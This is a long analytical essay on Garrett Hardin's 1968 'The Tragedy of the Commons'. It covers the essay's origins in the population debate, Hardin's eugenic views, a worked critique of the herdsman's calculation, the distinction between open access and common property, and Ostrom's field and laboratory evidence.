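# Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968): its argument and reception

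## The author, the occasion and the outline of the essay

*The Tragedy of the Commons* is a six-page essay by the American biologist Garrett Hardin (1915–2003), published in the journal *Science* on 13 December 1968. Its best-known passage describes a pasture that anyone may use. Each herdsman gains by adding animals, so they all do, until overgrazing ruins the pasture for everyone. Hardin's own subject, however, was human population growth. In the subtitle, he states that "The population problem has no technical solution" and calls for "a fundamental extension in morality", by which he meant that people must give up the freedom to have as many children as they choose. Economists and lawyers later adopted the pasture example, and it became a standard citation in arguments about property and natural resources.

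Hardin first made the argument in his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the society that publishes *Science*. He gave the address on 25 June 1968 at Utah State University in Logan. According to Locher's *Cold War Pastures* (2013), the main historical study of the essay's origins, Hardin then rewrote the talk and cut it by half. The issue that carried the essay also carried a notice of the association's symposium on the "World Food and Population Crisis", due two weeks later.

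### Hardin before 1968

Hardin studied zoology at the University of Chicago in the 1930s under the ecologist Warder Allee. Ecologists there were very interested in the S-shaped or "logistic" curve, which the biologist Raymond Pearl had proposed in 1920 as a law of population growth. A population of size N grows at the rate rN(1 − N/K), where r is its growth rate when resources are plentiful. Growth is almost exponential while N is small and stops when N reaches the ceiling K. According to Locher, Allee expected human populations to level off because people would voluntarily have fewer children as they neared the limits of their subsistence, while Hardin expected famine, war and epidemics to stop the growth.

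For his doctorate at Stanford, Hardin grew single-celled organisms and watched how they responded to changes in their food and to competing species. He spent the war years at a Carnegie Institution laboratory, working on algae as a possible food. Bajema's *Garrett James Hardin* (1991), an admiring tribute for Hardin's seventy-fifth birthday, explains that he had little enthusiasm for this work because he thought more food would only postpone the population problem. In 1946 he moved to the college that became the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he had a heavy teaching load and no research space. He gave up laboratory work and wrote a textbook.

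His best-known scientific paper before 1968 was theoretical. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) put an existing idea in ecology into four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same territory and make their living in exactly the same way, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually replace the other. Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary bank that pays one of its two depositors 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever the two accounts together reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to its size. The confiscations do not change the ratio between the accounts, but the difference in interest slowly does. Accounts that started equal would reach a ratio of a thousand to one after about 70,000 years, which is quick on a geological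 scale.

Hardin also held that no observation could by itself refute the principle. If two apparently identical species keep living side by side, the ecologist concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way and looks for the difference. Hardin thought this legitimate because scientists test whole systems of ideas, not single laws. He also applied the principle to economics, arguing that unrestrained competition ends in monopoly unless people pass laws to stop it.

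The pasture argument of 1968 has much the same structure, in which an outcome follows from a few stipulations about competitors. It can also be defended in the same way. When a critic points to a shared pasture that lasted for centuries, a defender can reply that it was never a commons in Hardin's sense, much as the ecologist looks for the hidden difference between the two species.

The 1950 textbook shows what Hardin thought governments should do about resources and births. He praised the federal measures against soil erosion that followed the Dust Bowl, and argued that forests need public intervention because timber companies plan only for the short term. He was also a eugenicist who wanted policy to change which people reproduce. In Locher's summary, Hardin believed that intelligence is hereditary and that the least able people have the most children, and concluded that average intelligence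 would fall. He therefore supported the sterilisation of people then labelled "feeble minded", and looked for incentives for the best educated to have larger families. He was defending an existing practice, since California, where he taught, kept a sterilisation programme running into the 1960s.

Readers can disagree about how much of this carries over into the 1968 essay. The pasture argument does not depend on it, but the passages on conscience come closer, because Hardin reasons there about which kinds of people leave more descendants. Locher attributes Hardin's distrust of voluntary birth control partly to a fear for the country's genetic stock, though the evidence he cites for that motive is a 1992 interview.

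By the early 1960s Hardin was as much an advocate as a biologist. In a 1963 paper he described population as a system with a thermostat, in which disease, famine and war push numbers down. He argued that modern medicine had weakened one of these three checks in poor countries, and that only birth control could restore the balance without famine. That autumn he lectured on abortion reform to more than 900 people at Santa Barbara, and the next day women began telephoning him for help finding a safe abortion. In 1964 he published an anthology on population. Bajema points out that it already included the nineteenth-century passage on overgrazed commons that Hardin would use in his 1968 essay.

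### The population debate, 1948–1968

Hardin was a neo-Malthusian. Thomas Malthus had argued in the late eighteenth century that population tends to outgrow its food supply, and neo-Malthusians add that societies should therefore limit births. The view gained a large American audience in 1948 through the best-seller *Road to Survival* by William Vogt, a specialist in resource conservation. Vogt blamed the exhaustion of the world's resources chiefly on population growth in poor countries, where disease and early death no longer held numbers down. He wanted rich countries to promote contraception, make aid conditional on birth-control campaigns and pay people who volunteered for sterilisation. Hardin read the book when it came out, but he had already held such views for years.

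The Hugh Moore Fund popularized the phrase "population bomb" in a 1954 pamphlet, whose annual editions ran to more than two million copies. The biologist Paul Ehrlich borrowed the phrase for the title of *The Population Bomb*, which went on sale in May 1968, a month before Hardin's Logan address, and went through three printings that year and seven more in 1969. Readers had in mind the famine of 1966–67 in Bihar, India. The United States had sent a very large amount of food, partly because it worried that a hungry, nonaligned India would look to Communist China for its model of development.

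*Population Policy* (1967), by the Berkeley sociologist Kingsley Davis, was the most direct prompt for Hardin's essay. It appeared in *Science* that November, when more than thirty governments were running or planning "family planning" programmes, which meant distributing contraceptives. Davis argued that such programmes help couples have the number of children they want, and that couples want too many. He did not object to contraceptives themselves.

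Davis's main case was Taiwan, the showpiece of the movement. Taiwanese women who married and lived through their childbearing years had been having an average of about 6.5 children. Davis estimated from surveys that the figure would fall to about 4.5 if every woman used perfect contraception and had exactly the number of children she wanted. Even if the programme succeeded that completely, the population would still grow by nearly 3 percent a year and double in under 25 years. He saw no reason why "millions of decisions about family size", each made in a couple's own interest, should add up to what society needs.

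Locher's description of Davis as a defender of coercive measures needs some qualification. Davis wrote that governments need not resort to direct compulsion over births, and most of his suggestions were financial: a tax on children, a substantial fee for a marriage licence, payments to people who accept sterilisation, and an end to tax exemptions for parents. Yet he also proposed coercion, though he was reluctant to call it that. The same list includes a requirement to abort illegitimate pregnancies, and he also suggested that governments could require women to work outside the home.

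*Science* printed replies in February 1968. The opening letter in the exchange, *Obstacles to Population Control* (1968), by Jaffe, Sweezy and Davis, calls Davis's article excellent and complains only that he understated how little research went into anything but family planning. Others, according to Locher, accepted his diagnosis but disputed his methods. In May, a United Nations conference in Tehran closed with a statement that families have the right to decide how many children to have. Locher concludes that Hardin sent his essay to *Science* to back Davis and keep the dispute going. The texts fit that reading well. Davis had argued that private decisions about family size would not add up to a public good, and Hardin illustrated why they would not and argued openly for coercion.

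### Commons, open access and common property

Much of the later argument about the essay depends on the meaning of "commons". Hardin used the word in an unusual sense, for a resource that anyone may use without limit, while most later scholarship uses it for a resource that a community shares under its own rules.

Suppose the pasture can feed 100 cows year after year. This is its carrying capacity, the number of animals (or people) that a place can support without being damaged. Carrying capacity resembles the ceiling K in the logistic equation, but K stays fixed whatever the population does. A herd that exceeds the carrying capacity of a real pasture can strip the turf and leave land that feeds only 60 cows. Twenty households live nearby, and each keeps five cows.

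The pasture is under open access if nobody has the right to keep anyone else's animals off it. A household may bring a sixth cow, and a drover from the next valley may bring thirty. The owner of each extra cow gets its milk, while the other users bear most of the loss of grass. Economists call such a loss an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it.

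Now suppose that the village owns the pasture collectively, turns strangers away and allows each household five cows. This is common property, which means that a defined group owns the resource, can exclude outsiders and sets rules for its members. The herd stops at 100. Everybody still shares the grass, and no household has bought or fenced any of the land. The arrangement can fail, since somebody has to count the cows and five per household may be too many in a drought. But these are problems of managing a rule, which open access lacks.

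Hardin's pasture is open-access. He later called it the "unmanaged commons", and using that name in 1968 would have avoided much argument. Locher notes that the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup was already criticising the essay on this point by 1971, using an old legal distinction between things that belong to nobody (*res nullius*) and things that belong to a community (*res communis*).

### The essay in its own order

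Locher finds the essay "fairly unstructured", full of digressions and returns to earlier points. That describes the paragraphs better than the headings, which follow a fairly clear order. Hardin divided the text into an untitled opening and nine parts with headings. The pasture example takes up a few paragraphs of the third part in the list below. Population is the subject of the first two parts and of nearly everything from the sixth onward.

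1. *Untitled opening.* Hardin begins with the nuclear arms race, which two government advisers had said no advance in science could resolve. He puts population growth in the same class of problem.
2. *What Shall We Maximize?* A finite world can support only a finite population, and the largest possible population would not be the best off.
3. *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons.* Here is the pasture, which Hardin took from an 1833 pamphlet by the economist William Forster Lloyd. He goes on to grazing on federal land, ocean fisheries and crowded national parks, and says that society can either sell such things or keep them public and ration their use.
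4. *Pollution.* The same reasoning runs in reverse when people put waste into shared air and water.
5. *How To Legislate Temperance?* Whether an act does harm depends on the conditions in which people do it, so the law must leave much to administrators.
6. *Freedom To Breed Is Intolerable.* In a welfare state parents do not bear the full cost of their children, and Hardin rejects the United Nations' position that family size is for the family alone to decide.
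7. *Conscience Is Self-Eliminating.* People who respond to appeals for restraint will have fewer descendants than people who ignore them.
8. *Pathogenic Effects of Conscience.* Such appeals also do psychological harm to those who hear them.
9. *Mutual Coercion Mutually Agreed upon.* Hardin proposes restrictions, taxes or penalties that a majority of the people they bind have accepted.
10. *Recognition of Necessity.* As populations grew, people gave up the commons first in gathering food and then, still incompletely, in disposing of waste. Hardin asks them to give it up in breeding.

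## The herdsman's calculation and the conditions it needs

Hardin begins with "a pasture open to all", on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. This may do no harm for centuries, because tribal wars, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals well below the land's carrying capacity. Then society becomes stable, the herds grow and the pasture fills up.

Each herdsman now asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He keeps all the money from selling it, so Hardin puts the gain at "nearly +1". The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his part is only a fraction of −1. The sum is positive, so he adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way. Hardin concludes that the system "compels him to increase his herd without limit" on limited land, and that all of them are heading for ruin.

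Hardin took the word "tragedy" from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who found the essence of dramatic tragedy in "the solemnity of the remorseless working of things" rather than in unhappiness. In this sense, a tragedy is an outcome that people cannot escape even if they see it coming. Hardin therefore argued that free use of a shared pasture must end in ruin once war and disease no longer keep the herds small, not just that people often overgraze it. His critics mainly dispute the claim that ruin is inevitable.

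### Lloyd's pasture

Lloyd's 1833 pamphlet was titled *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population*. Hardin unfairly described Lloyd as "a mathematical amateur". Lloyd was professor of political economy at Oxford and one of the first economists to identify marginal utility (Banner 2018, *The Banality of the Commons*).

Lloyd was trying to fill a gap in Malthus's argument, which held that people have children they cannot feed because passion overcomes reason. Lloyd thought that reasonable people would do the same. He began with two people who work together and split the proceeds. If one works harder, half of the extra goes to the other, so each has only half the usual motive to work. If they share a purse, each spends a guinea as casually as he would spend half a guinea of his own. With a very large number of partners, the motive to work or save disappears.

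When an owner adds cattle to his own fully stocked field, they take grass from the cattle he already has, but on a common they take most of their grass from other people's cattle. Lloyd thought the labour market was a common of this kind. In his comparison, a child enters it with a pair of hands much as a calf enters the pasture with a set of teeth.

Lloyd's text gives little support for the idea that his users failed to notice the damage while Hardin's calculated it. Lloyd wrote that in a large enough group each person's interest in the result may be so small "as to elude perception", but also that each man "can clearly foresee the consequences of his actions" and still behaves as if he could not reason. The two accounts differ more in how they end. Lloyd expected people to stock the common "to the point of saturation" and asked why the cattle there were "so puny and stunted", which describes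 a poor, crowded pasture that stays in use. Hardin added the endless growth and the ruin, as Fairlie also observes in *A Short History of Enclosure in Britain*.

### Testing the arithmetic

Hardin's figures are not enough to produce a tragedy. The natural reading of "a fraction of −1" is that each extra animal does total damage of exactly 1. If ten herdsmen share the damage equally and each adds an animal, each gains 1 from his own animal and loses 1 to the overgrazing, a tenth for each of the ten added animals, so nobody is worse off.

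The group loses from an extra animal only if the total damage it does, D, is greater than 1. The owner still gains from adding it only if his share of that damage, D/10, is less than 1. The trap exists only while D is between 1 and 10, the number of herdsmen. Hardin treated his two numbers as fixed, which is why his herdsman never stops adding animals. On a real pasture, both numbers change as the herd grows. Each new animal finds less to eat, so it is worth less to its owner, and it takes food from more animals.

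Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and each animal is worth 100 − X when X animals graze there. The total value, X(100 − X), peaks at 2,500 with 50 animals, each worth 50. If every herdsman has five animals, each herd is worth 250.

Now one of them adds a sixth animal. There are 51 animals worth 49 each, so his herd is worth 294 and he has gained 44. The other nine herdsmen own 45 animals, each now worth 1 less, so together they have lost 45. The group as a whole has lost only 1, which may be why the first few extra animals cause so little alarm.

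The others respond by doing the same, and the herd settles at about 90 animals, or nine each. Every animal is now worth 10, every herd is worth 90, and the total has fallen from 2,500 to about 900. A herdsman who adds a tenth animal will have ten worth 9 each, which is still 90, so he has no reason to continue. The rule about D gives the same answer. The 51st animal is worth 49 and lowers the value of the 50 already there by a total of 50, so D is just above 1. The 91st is worth 9 and lowers the value of the other 90 by a total of 90, so D has reached 10, the number of herdsmen.

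The argument for overuse therefore still holds, and the loss is large, but it does not follow that herds increase "without limit". The loss grows with the number of herdsmen. Four would stop at 80 animals worth 1,600 in all, and ninety-nine would stop at 99 animals worth 99 in all. If newcomers can keep arriving, the value of the pasture to its users falls to nothing, as the economist H. Scott Gordon had shown for fisheries in 1954.

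The example is a special case of a model in Dasgupta's *Common Property Resources* (2005). N herdsmen pay p for each cow, and a herd of X cows gives F(X) units of milk, with each additional cow adding less than the one before. The cows mingle and eat equally, so a herdsman with x cows gets the fraction x/X of the milk, and his profit is xF(X)/X − px. Each herdsman ignores how much his cows reduce the others' milk, and Dasgupta shows that the herd they end up with is larger than the efficient one. But the price of a cow also gives each herdsman a reason to stop adding them. Fairlie makes this point in practical terms, arguing that as returns on extra stock fall, a farmer does better to put his money elsewhere, and that in pre-industrial farming few people could feed a large herd through the winter.

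### Whether the grass grows back

In the worked example, the damage lasts only as long as the crowding. If the herdsmen go back to 50 animals next spring, the pasture is worth 2,500 again. To show lasting ruin, the example would need a further assumption about how grass recovers from grazing.

The logistic curve that Hardin knew from his student days can supply one. Suppose that the pasture holds at most 400 tonnes of grass, and that when G tonnes are standing, G(1 − G/400) tonnes grow back in a year. Regrowth is fastest at 200 tonnes, when it reaches 100 tonnes a year. If the pasture starts full, a herd that eats 90 tonnes a year thins the grass to about 263 tonnes and can then graze there indefinitely. A herd that eats 110 tonnes a year, only 20 tonnes more, removes at least 10 tonnes more than grows back each year, until nothing is left.

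Real land can do worse than this, since overgrazing can also lower the ceiling. Hardin mentioned erosion and weeds on federal grazing land, but he left regrowth out of the herdsman's sum, and we cannot tell from the sum alone whether self-interested herdsmen will stop at 90 tonnes or go on to 110. That depends partly on costs. Dasgupta showed in 1982 that open access need not ruin a renewable resource if extraction is expensive relative to what the resource is worth. He had in mind tropical rainforests, which were safe until the chainsaw arrived, and ocean fisheries, which were safe until boats could track schools of fish and trawl the sea bottom. On this view, new technology can ruin a resource that people had used freely for centuries, even if no one's motives change.

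### Open access and the English commons

Another objection concerns where the calculation applies, rather than the calculation itself. Ciriacy-Wantrup developed his complaint about Hardin's use of "commons" in a 1975 article on common property, written with the economist Richard Bishop. Locher cites the article as an early statement of the "fundamental objection". Under common property, no herdsman is free to make the choice that Hardin gives him.

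Lloyd had been describing English commons. In *No Tragedy of the Commons* (1985), the political scientist Susan Cox argued that these were never open to the general public, and that villagers with grazing rights could not use them without limit. The usual limit was the stint, a cap on the number of animals each holder could graze. Appell (1993), in *Hardin's Myth of the Commons*, cites a claim that the size of a farmer's arable holding set his limit on the pasture. The historian Arthur McEvoy, quoted by Fairlie, describes farmers meeting twice a year at the manor court to plan the coming months, where they would have penalised anyone who took too much.

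English writers complained of overgrazing long before Lloyd, and Banner has collected their complaints. In 1652 Walter Blith, a writer on farming, attacked "Unlimited Commons" where everyone grazed as many animals as they could get. Every four or five years, he wrote, a rot among the sheep wiped out whatever the overstockers had gained. He valued one pasture at £300 in common and a neighbouring enclosed one at nearly £1,000. In 1786 the physician Joseph Townsend wrote that "our commons, without stint, starve all our cattle".

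These men were arguing against common ownership, so their figures warrant some caution, and defenders of the common fields replied at the time that established norms governed how the fields were used. But the complaints fit the narrower claim fairly well. Blith described commons that were "unlimited" and Townsend described commons "without stint", so both kinds lacked the rule Cox describes.

The history also casts doubt on Hardin's explanation for why shared pastures lasted. He credited war, poaching and disease, which implies that sharing should break down as numbers rise. But Fairlie cites work by the historian Joan Thirsk suggesting that England's open fields, where villagers farmed scattered strips and grazed their animals together after the harvest, often developed late in the Middle Ages, possibly in response to population pressure. Dasgupta, who is no enthusiast for communal ownership,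 calls grazing land "a most unfortunate example" and thinks the atmosphere and the open seas fit the argument much better.

### Herdsmen who talk to one another

McEvoy also complained that the farmers on Hardin's pasture never seem to speak. Hardin's argument assumes this silence without stating it. In *The Drama of the Commons*, Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) list what the tragedy requires: people care only about themselves, nothing prevents access, and communication, trust and binding agreements are missing or ineffective.

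Even selfish herdsmen may restrain themselves if they expect to meet again. Suppose the ten herdsmen agree to keep five animals each, and to go back to nine if anyone cheats. With 45 other animals on the pasture, a cheat does best with 27 or 28 of his own, which earn him 756 that year, 506 more than the 250 he would earn by keeping the agreement. Every year afterwards he earns 90, which is 160 less. Cheating therefore pays only if he values next year's income at less than about 76 percent of this year's. Dasgupta proves more generally that such agreements can hold when people do not discount the future too heavily. The herdsmen must also be able to see how many animals each of them keeps.

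The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, looked for communities that had managed this. One of the cases in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss Alpine village studied by the anthropologist Robert Netting. In 1483 its residents signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared alpine pasture, forest and waste land. Buying land in the village did not give outsiders grazing rights. A regulation of 1517 allowed no one to send more cows up to the pasture in summer than he could feed through the winter. Villagers grew their winter hay on private plots, so a family's own land limited its use of the shared land, much as the arable holding is said to have done in England. The rule was easy to check by counting cows, a local official could fine offenders and keep half the fine, and the arrangement lasted for centuries.

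Ostrom also tested the argument in the laboratory with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner, in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). In the main version, eight students each received 25 tokens in every round. A token placed in a safe market earned a fixed return of 5. Tokens in a shared pool earned more at first, but the return per token fell as more were added. With X tokens in the pool, the group earned 23X − 0.25X², divided among the members in proportion to the tokens each had put in. The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool. Players who each maximise their own return would put in 64 between them, and would get about 39 percent of the greatest possible gain over the safe market.

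Players who could not communicate did worse than that, earning about 21 percent of the possible gain. One chance to talk raised the figure to 55 percent, and repeated discussion raised it to 73 percent. Groups that talked once and chose their own system of fines reached 93 percent, or 90 percent after subtracting the cost of the fines.

Hardin's prediction holds up well under his conditions, as Ostrom accepted. In a 2007 article quoted in Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello's *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (2019), she wrote that researchers had "repeatedly generated" the tragedy among subjects who decide independently and anonymously. Letting subjects talk to each other changed the results, even though nothing they said was binding and standard game theory predicts no effect.

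This evidence doesn't show how often communities succeed. Ostrom picked Törbel because its institutions had lasted, and eight students in a room can agree far more easily than the fishing fleets of several nations. Dietz and colleagues report that three decades of field research found tragedies, successes and many cases in between. Dasgupta warns that communal arrangements are fragile when markets develop around them, and that some members may get a much smaller share than others. In his model, a long-term arrangement can even leave some people worse off than if they had never joined it.

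### The missing word

Hardin gave ground on the main point in the early 1990s when, according to Fairlie, he wrote that his title should have been "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons". In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998), he judged from the critical literature that his "weightiest mistake" had been to omit the adjective "unmanaged". He said that he and Lloyd had analysed only a subset of commons, those where people feel free to help themselves.

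This concession is substantial, because it means that shared use does not in itself lead to ruin and that a shared pasture with working rules is not a counterexample, since the argument never covered it. Fairlie thinks the concession destroys the original thesis, because the logic cannot be "remorseless" if good management prevents the collapse. That goes a little too far, since the 1968 text did specify a pasture "open to all", and a conclusion can follow strictly from a condition that people can change. But Hardin had drawn conclusions about "the commons" without repeating the condition, and many readers took him to mean shared ownership in general.

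Hardin kept two claims. The first was that a managed commons is "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise", and that either may work or fail. Törbel fits neither category well, since its villagers owned the pasture together, fed their cows from private plots and made their own rules. The second was that in an unmanaged commons "ruin is inevitable", because overuse reduces the carrying capacity. The herdsman's calculation had lacked this premise about regrowth. Even with it, ruin is not inevitable, because herdsmen may find extra animals unprofitable and stop adding them while the grass can still recover.

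## Pollution, population growth and the case for coercion

Hardin began the essay with problems that have no "technical solution", meaning one that changes only the techniques of natural science and requires little or no change in people's values or morality. His example was noughts and crosses. A player can beat an opponent who understands the game only by abandoning it, for example by hitting the opponent over the head or falsifying the score. Hardin thought overpopulation was a similar problem, but that most people who worried about it hoped new strains of wheat or farming the seas would let them avoid its evils without giving up any privileges.

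Anyone can work through the possible games of noughts and crosses to check Hardin's claim that a player can't force a win against a perfect opponent. On population, he argued that a finite world can support only a finite number of people, so growth must eventually fall to zero. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish when growth must stop or what will stop it.

Hardin added that the largest possible population would be miserable. A person needs about 1,600 kilocalories a day to stay alive, and work, sport and music all take more. A world that produced 16 trillion kilocalories of food a day could keep 10 billion people barely alive, or give 5 billion people 3,200 each. The best population is therefore smaller than the largest possible one. He doubted that couples deciding separately would reach it, and noted that no prosperous population had yet had zero growth for any length of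 time.

### The commons in reverse

Polluters put something into a commons instead of taking something out. Hardin's examples were sewage in rivers, fumes in the air and ugly advertising signs in the line of sight. Like the herdsman, the polluter gets the full benefit of his action but bears only part of the harm. Suppose fifty factories share a lake. Treating one factory's waste costs 10 a year, while dumping it causes damage of 100, shared equally among the fifty. An owner who dumps saves 10 and loses only 2 from his own waste. If all fifty dump, each saves 10 but loses 100.

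Private property can protect a pasture by making the owner bear the whole loss from overgrazing, but nobody can easily fence the air or a river. Hardin therefore wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. In the lake example, any charge above 8 would be enough.

Hardin also thought that private property can encourage pollution. A factory owner whose property line runs down the middle of a stream may well think that he has a "natural right" to dirty the water on his side. The mud flows downstream, so the owner loses almost nothing by it and has little reason to agree to a rule. On the pasture, by contrast, overgrazing hurts all the herdsmen, so all of them could gain from a limit.

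Hardin called pollution "a consequence of population". His grandfather used to say that flowing water purifies itself every ten miles, and this was nearly true while few people lived along the rivers. But waste also depends on how much each person discharges, which can change much faster than population. In the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), Kevin Kuruc concludes that low birth rates will bring little environmental benefit this century, because population changes over generations and emissions have to fall sooner.

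Hardin also drew a general principle from the frontier, that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. In his example, a plainsman who killed a bison in the early nineteenth century, ate the tongue and left the rest was not being wasteful in any important sense. By 1968 only a few thousand bison remained, and the same act would have been appalling. For the same reason, Hardin argued, nobody can tell from a photograph of a man killing an elephant whether he is harming anyone.

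### From pollution to childbearing

On this principle, a family of eight children might do harm in a crowded country but not in an empty one. But births are a commons in Hardin's sense only if parents can also pass some of the cost of their children on to other people. Hardin accepted this, writing that if every family depended on its own resources and the children of "improvident parents" starved, the public would have no interest in how many children people had. A welfare state doesn't let them starve, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost.

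A welfare state spreads the costs of children, but it also spreads their benefits. Most children grow up to pay taxes, and public pensions depend on those taxes. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, point out that falling fertility damages the finances of programmes such as US Social Security, because fewer workers pay for more retirees. Births are a commons only if their costs to others exceed their benefits to others, and Hardin never tried to add these up.

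The effect of population growth on living standards probably varies by place and period. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, uses simulations to estimate that low fertility will lower American living standards, but only slightly and after a long delay. In the simulations, a return to replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation just replaces itself, would lower living standards for several decades. These results give some support to Hardin's worry about the burden of additional births, but the estimated burden is far smaller than the ruin he warned of.

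The welfare premise also applies poorly to the countries where populations were growing fastest. Hardin observed that the fastest-growing populations were generally the most miserable, and poor countries had the smallest welfare states. His case for those countries would have been stronger if he had dropped the premise and argued from shared land, water and air, which each extra person uses no matter who paid for their upbringing. Parents would still bear much of the burden of raising a child in money, time and health, which gives them a reason to stop having children, just as the price of a cow gives a herdsman a reason to stop adding to his herd.

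Hardin also worried about competition between groups, and asked what a welfare state should do about "the family, the religion, the race, or the class" that adopts "overbreeding" as a policy to increase its power. He named no group and gave no evidence that any had such a policy. The commons argument doesn't depend on any group having one, since it concerns parents who act separately and for their own reasons. The passage makes high fertility look like aggression, and suggests that the people to be restrained might be a minority whom others already distrust.

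### The right to decide family size

Hardin also attacked the United Nations. He wrote that some thirty nations had agreed in late 1967, on the basis of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that decisions about family size "must irrevocably rest with the family itself". He replied that people who love the truth must openly deny the declaration's validity.

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't contain the right Hardin was denying. Birke's *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)* explains that Article 16 gives adults the right to marry and found a family, and calls the family the natural and fundamental unit of society. The article doesn't mention family size, and its drafters did not discuss population growth. Campaigners for family planning began using it only in the 1960s.

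Hardin's account of the 1967 agreement is doubtful too. Thirty heads of state or government did sign the *Statement on Population by World Leaders*, which John D. Rockefeller III had organised. It describes the opportunity to decide the number and spacing of children as "a basic human right", but it doesn't include the sentence Hardin quoted. His footnote credits that sentence to U Thant, the UN secretary-general, in a family-planning newsletter. Hardin therefore seems to have attributed Thant's stronger wording to the thirty governments.

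The signatories called population growth a "great problem" that threatened the world, and they wanted governments to make it a principal element of long-range planning. When the Tehran conference endorsed the same right in 1968, it said couples should decide "freely and responsibly". Birke shows that governments and UN officials disagreed for years about which adverb should take priority. Some read "responsibly" as permission for the state to set limits, which is close to what Hardin wanted.

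### Conscience and inheritance

Hardin thought that asking people to have fewer children, rather than forcing them to, would be self-defeating. Those who responded would have fewer children, and because children tend to take after their parents, people willing to respond would make up a smaller share of each generation. He took this argument from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, and thought it held whether children inherit this willingness through their genes or learn it at home.

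Suppose two groups start equal in size. Couples in the restrained group have two children each, and couples in the other group have three. The ratio of restrained to unrestrained people then shrinks by a third every generation. After five generations the restrained group makes up about 12 percent of the population, and after ten about 2 percent.

This result assumes that every child adopts the parents' attitude, that nobody marries into the other group, that both groups have children at the same ages and have equally low child mortality, and that the difference in family size never changes. Darwin was more cautious and thought that the process might take "hundreds of generations". Hardin undermined the first assumption later in the essay, when he complained about inherited wealth and wrote that genetic recombination "continually makes a mockery of the doctrine of 'like father, like son'".

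Imperfect inheritance can reverse the outcome Hardin predicted. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, model a high-fertility group in which each woman has F daughters, a proportion p of whom keep their mother's habits. Without newcomers, the group shrinks whenever p × F is less than 1. Three children per couple means 1.5 daughters per woman, so Hardin's unrestrained group would shrink if fewer than two-thirds of its children wanted large families. If 60 percent did and the rest joined the restrained group, the restrained share would rise from 50 percent to 64 percent in one generation and 73 percent in two.

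The best recent case for Hardin's side comes from Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. They cite twin and family studies from rich countries suggesting that genes account for 20 to 40 percent of the differences in how many children people have. Their model reflects the fact that large families produce a disproportionate share of the next generation. If half of all couples have one child and half have three, the average couple has two children, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5. At a heritability of 30 percent, the next generation would have about 0.15 more children per couple. When Collins and Page added this effect to the UN's population model, projected world fertility in 2095–2100 rose from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman.

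Other estimates of the inherited part are lower. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites about 15 percent, from a study of birth intervals. In France, the link between the family sizes of parents and children was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*

More importantly, an inherited difference within a population doesn't fix the population's average. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries and found fertility falling in all but two. It also fell in each of the 16 groups into which they divided Indian women by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Collins and Page accept that cultural change could speed up or slow down the effect they predict. So far, cultural change has far outweighed that effect.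 Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find no rebound in places where the number of births per woman over a lifetime has fallen to a low level. Selection could still matter over a much longer period, but that gives little support to an argument for coercion "very soon".

Hardin claimed that the same reasoning applies to every appeal for restraint in using a commons. This is a mistake unless restraint also means having fewer children. Someone who stops dumping waste in a river may have just as many descendants as a neighbour who keeps dumping it.

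Hardin also objected to such appeals on psychological grounds. He thought a person who hears one also hears two threats, that others will openly condemn him if he refuses and secretly despise him as a simpleton if he complies while they take advantage. This may well describe an appeal to strangers who don't know what others will do, but it doesn't fit the students in Ostrom's experiments well once they could talk to each other.

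### Mutual coercion and the people who enforce it

Because he rejected appeals to conscience, Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". A bank robber treats the bank as a commons, he argued, and society forbids robbery rather than relying on the robber's sense of responsibility. Parking meters and fines are a milder form of coercion. They let drivers stay as long as they like but make it increasingly expensive. Hardin remarked that an advertising man might call this persuasion, but he preferred the candour of "coercion". In his view, people accept compulsory taxes, though nobody enjoys paying them, because voluntary taxes would favour people without a conscience.

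Hardin used "coercion" so broadly that his proposal to limit births is hard to assess. A parking meter and a ban on robbery restrict people in very different ways, and he never said which a limit on births would resemble. Majority consent is also weaker than "mutual" suggests, because the majority may not bear the restriction it votes for. Most drivers both pay for parking and benefit from finding a space, but a majority that already wants two children gives up nothing by voting to penalise members of a religious minority for having a fourth.

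Hardin conceded that coercive arrangements might be unjust, and compared them with inherited property. As "a genetically trained biologist", he thought that people who were biologically more fit to be "custodians of property and power" should legally inherit more. He used the example to argue that people accept an unjust system when the alternative is ruin, and did not propose changing the law. His argument for coercion does not depend on his remark about biological fitness, but the remark shows that in 1968 he still held the hereditary views of his 1950 textbook.

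In *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, the political scientist Beryl Crowe (1969) replied that Hardin had handed a problem with no technical solution to a political system that couldn't solve it either. Hardin had admitted that one person wants wilderness and another wants ski lodges, but believed that a society could find a way to weigh the two. Crowe thought this required common values, which Americans no longer had. People can bargain over interests, Crowe argued, but compromising on their values feels like betrayal.

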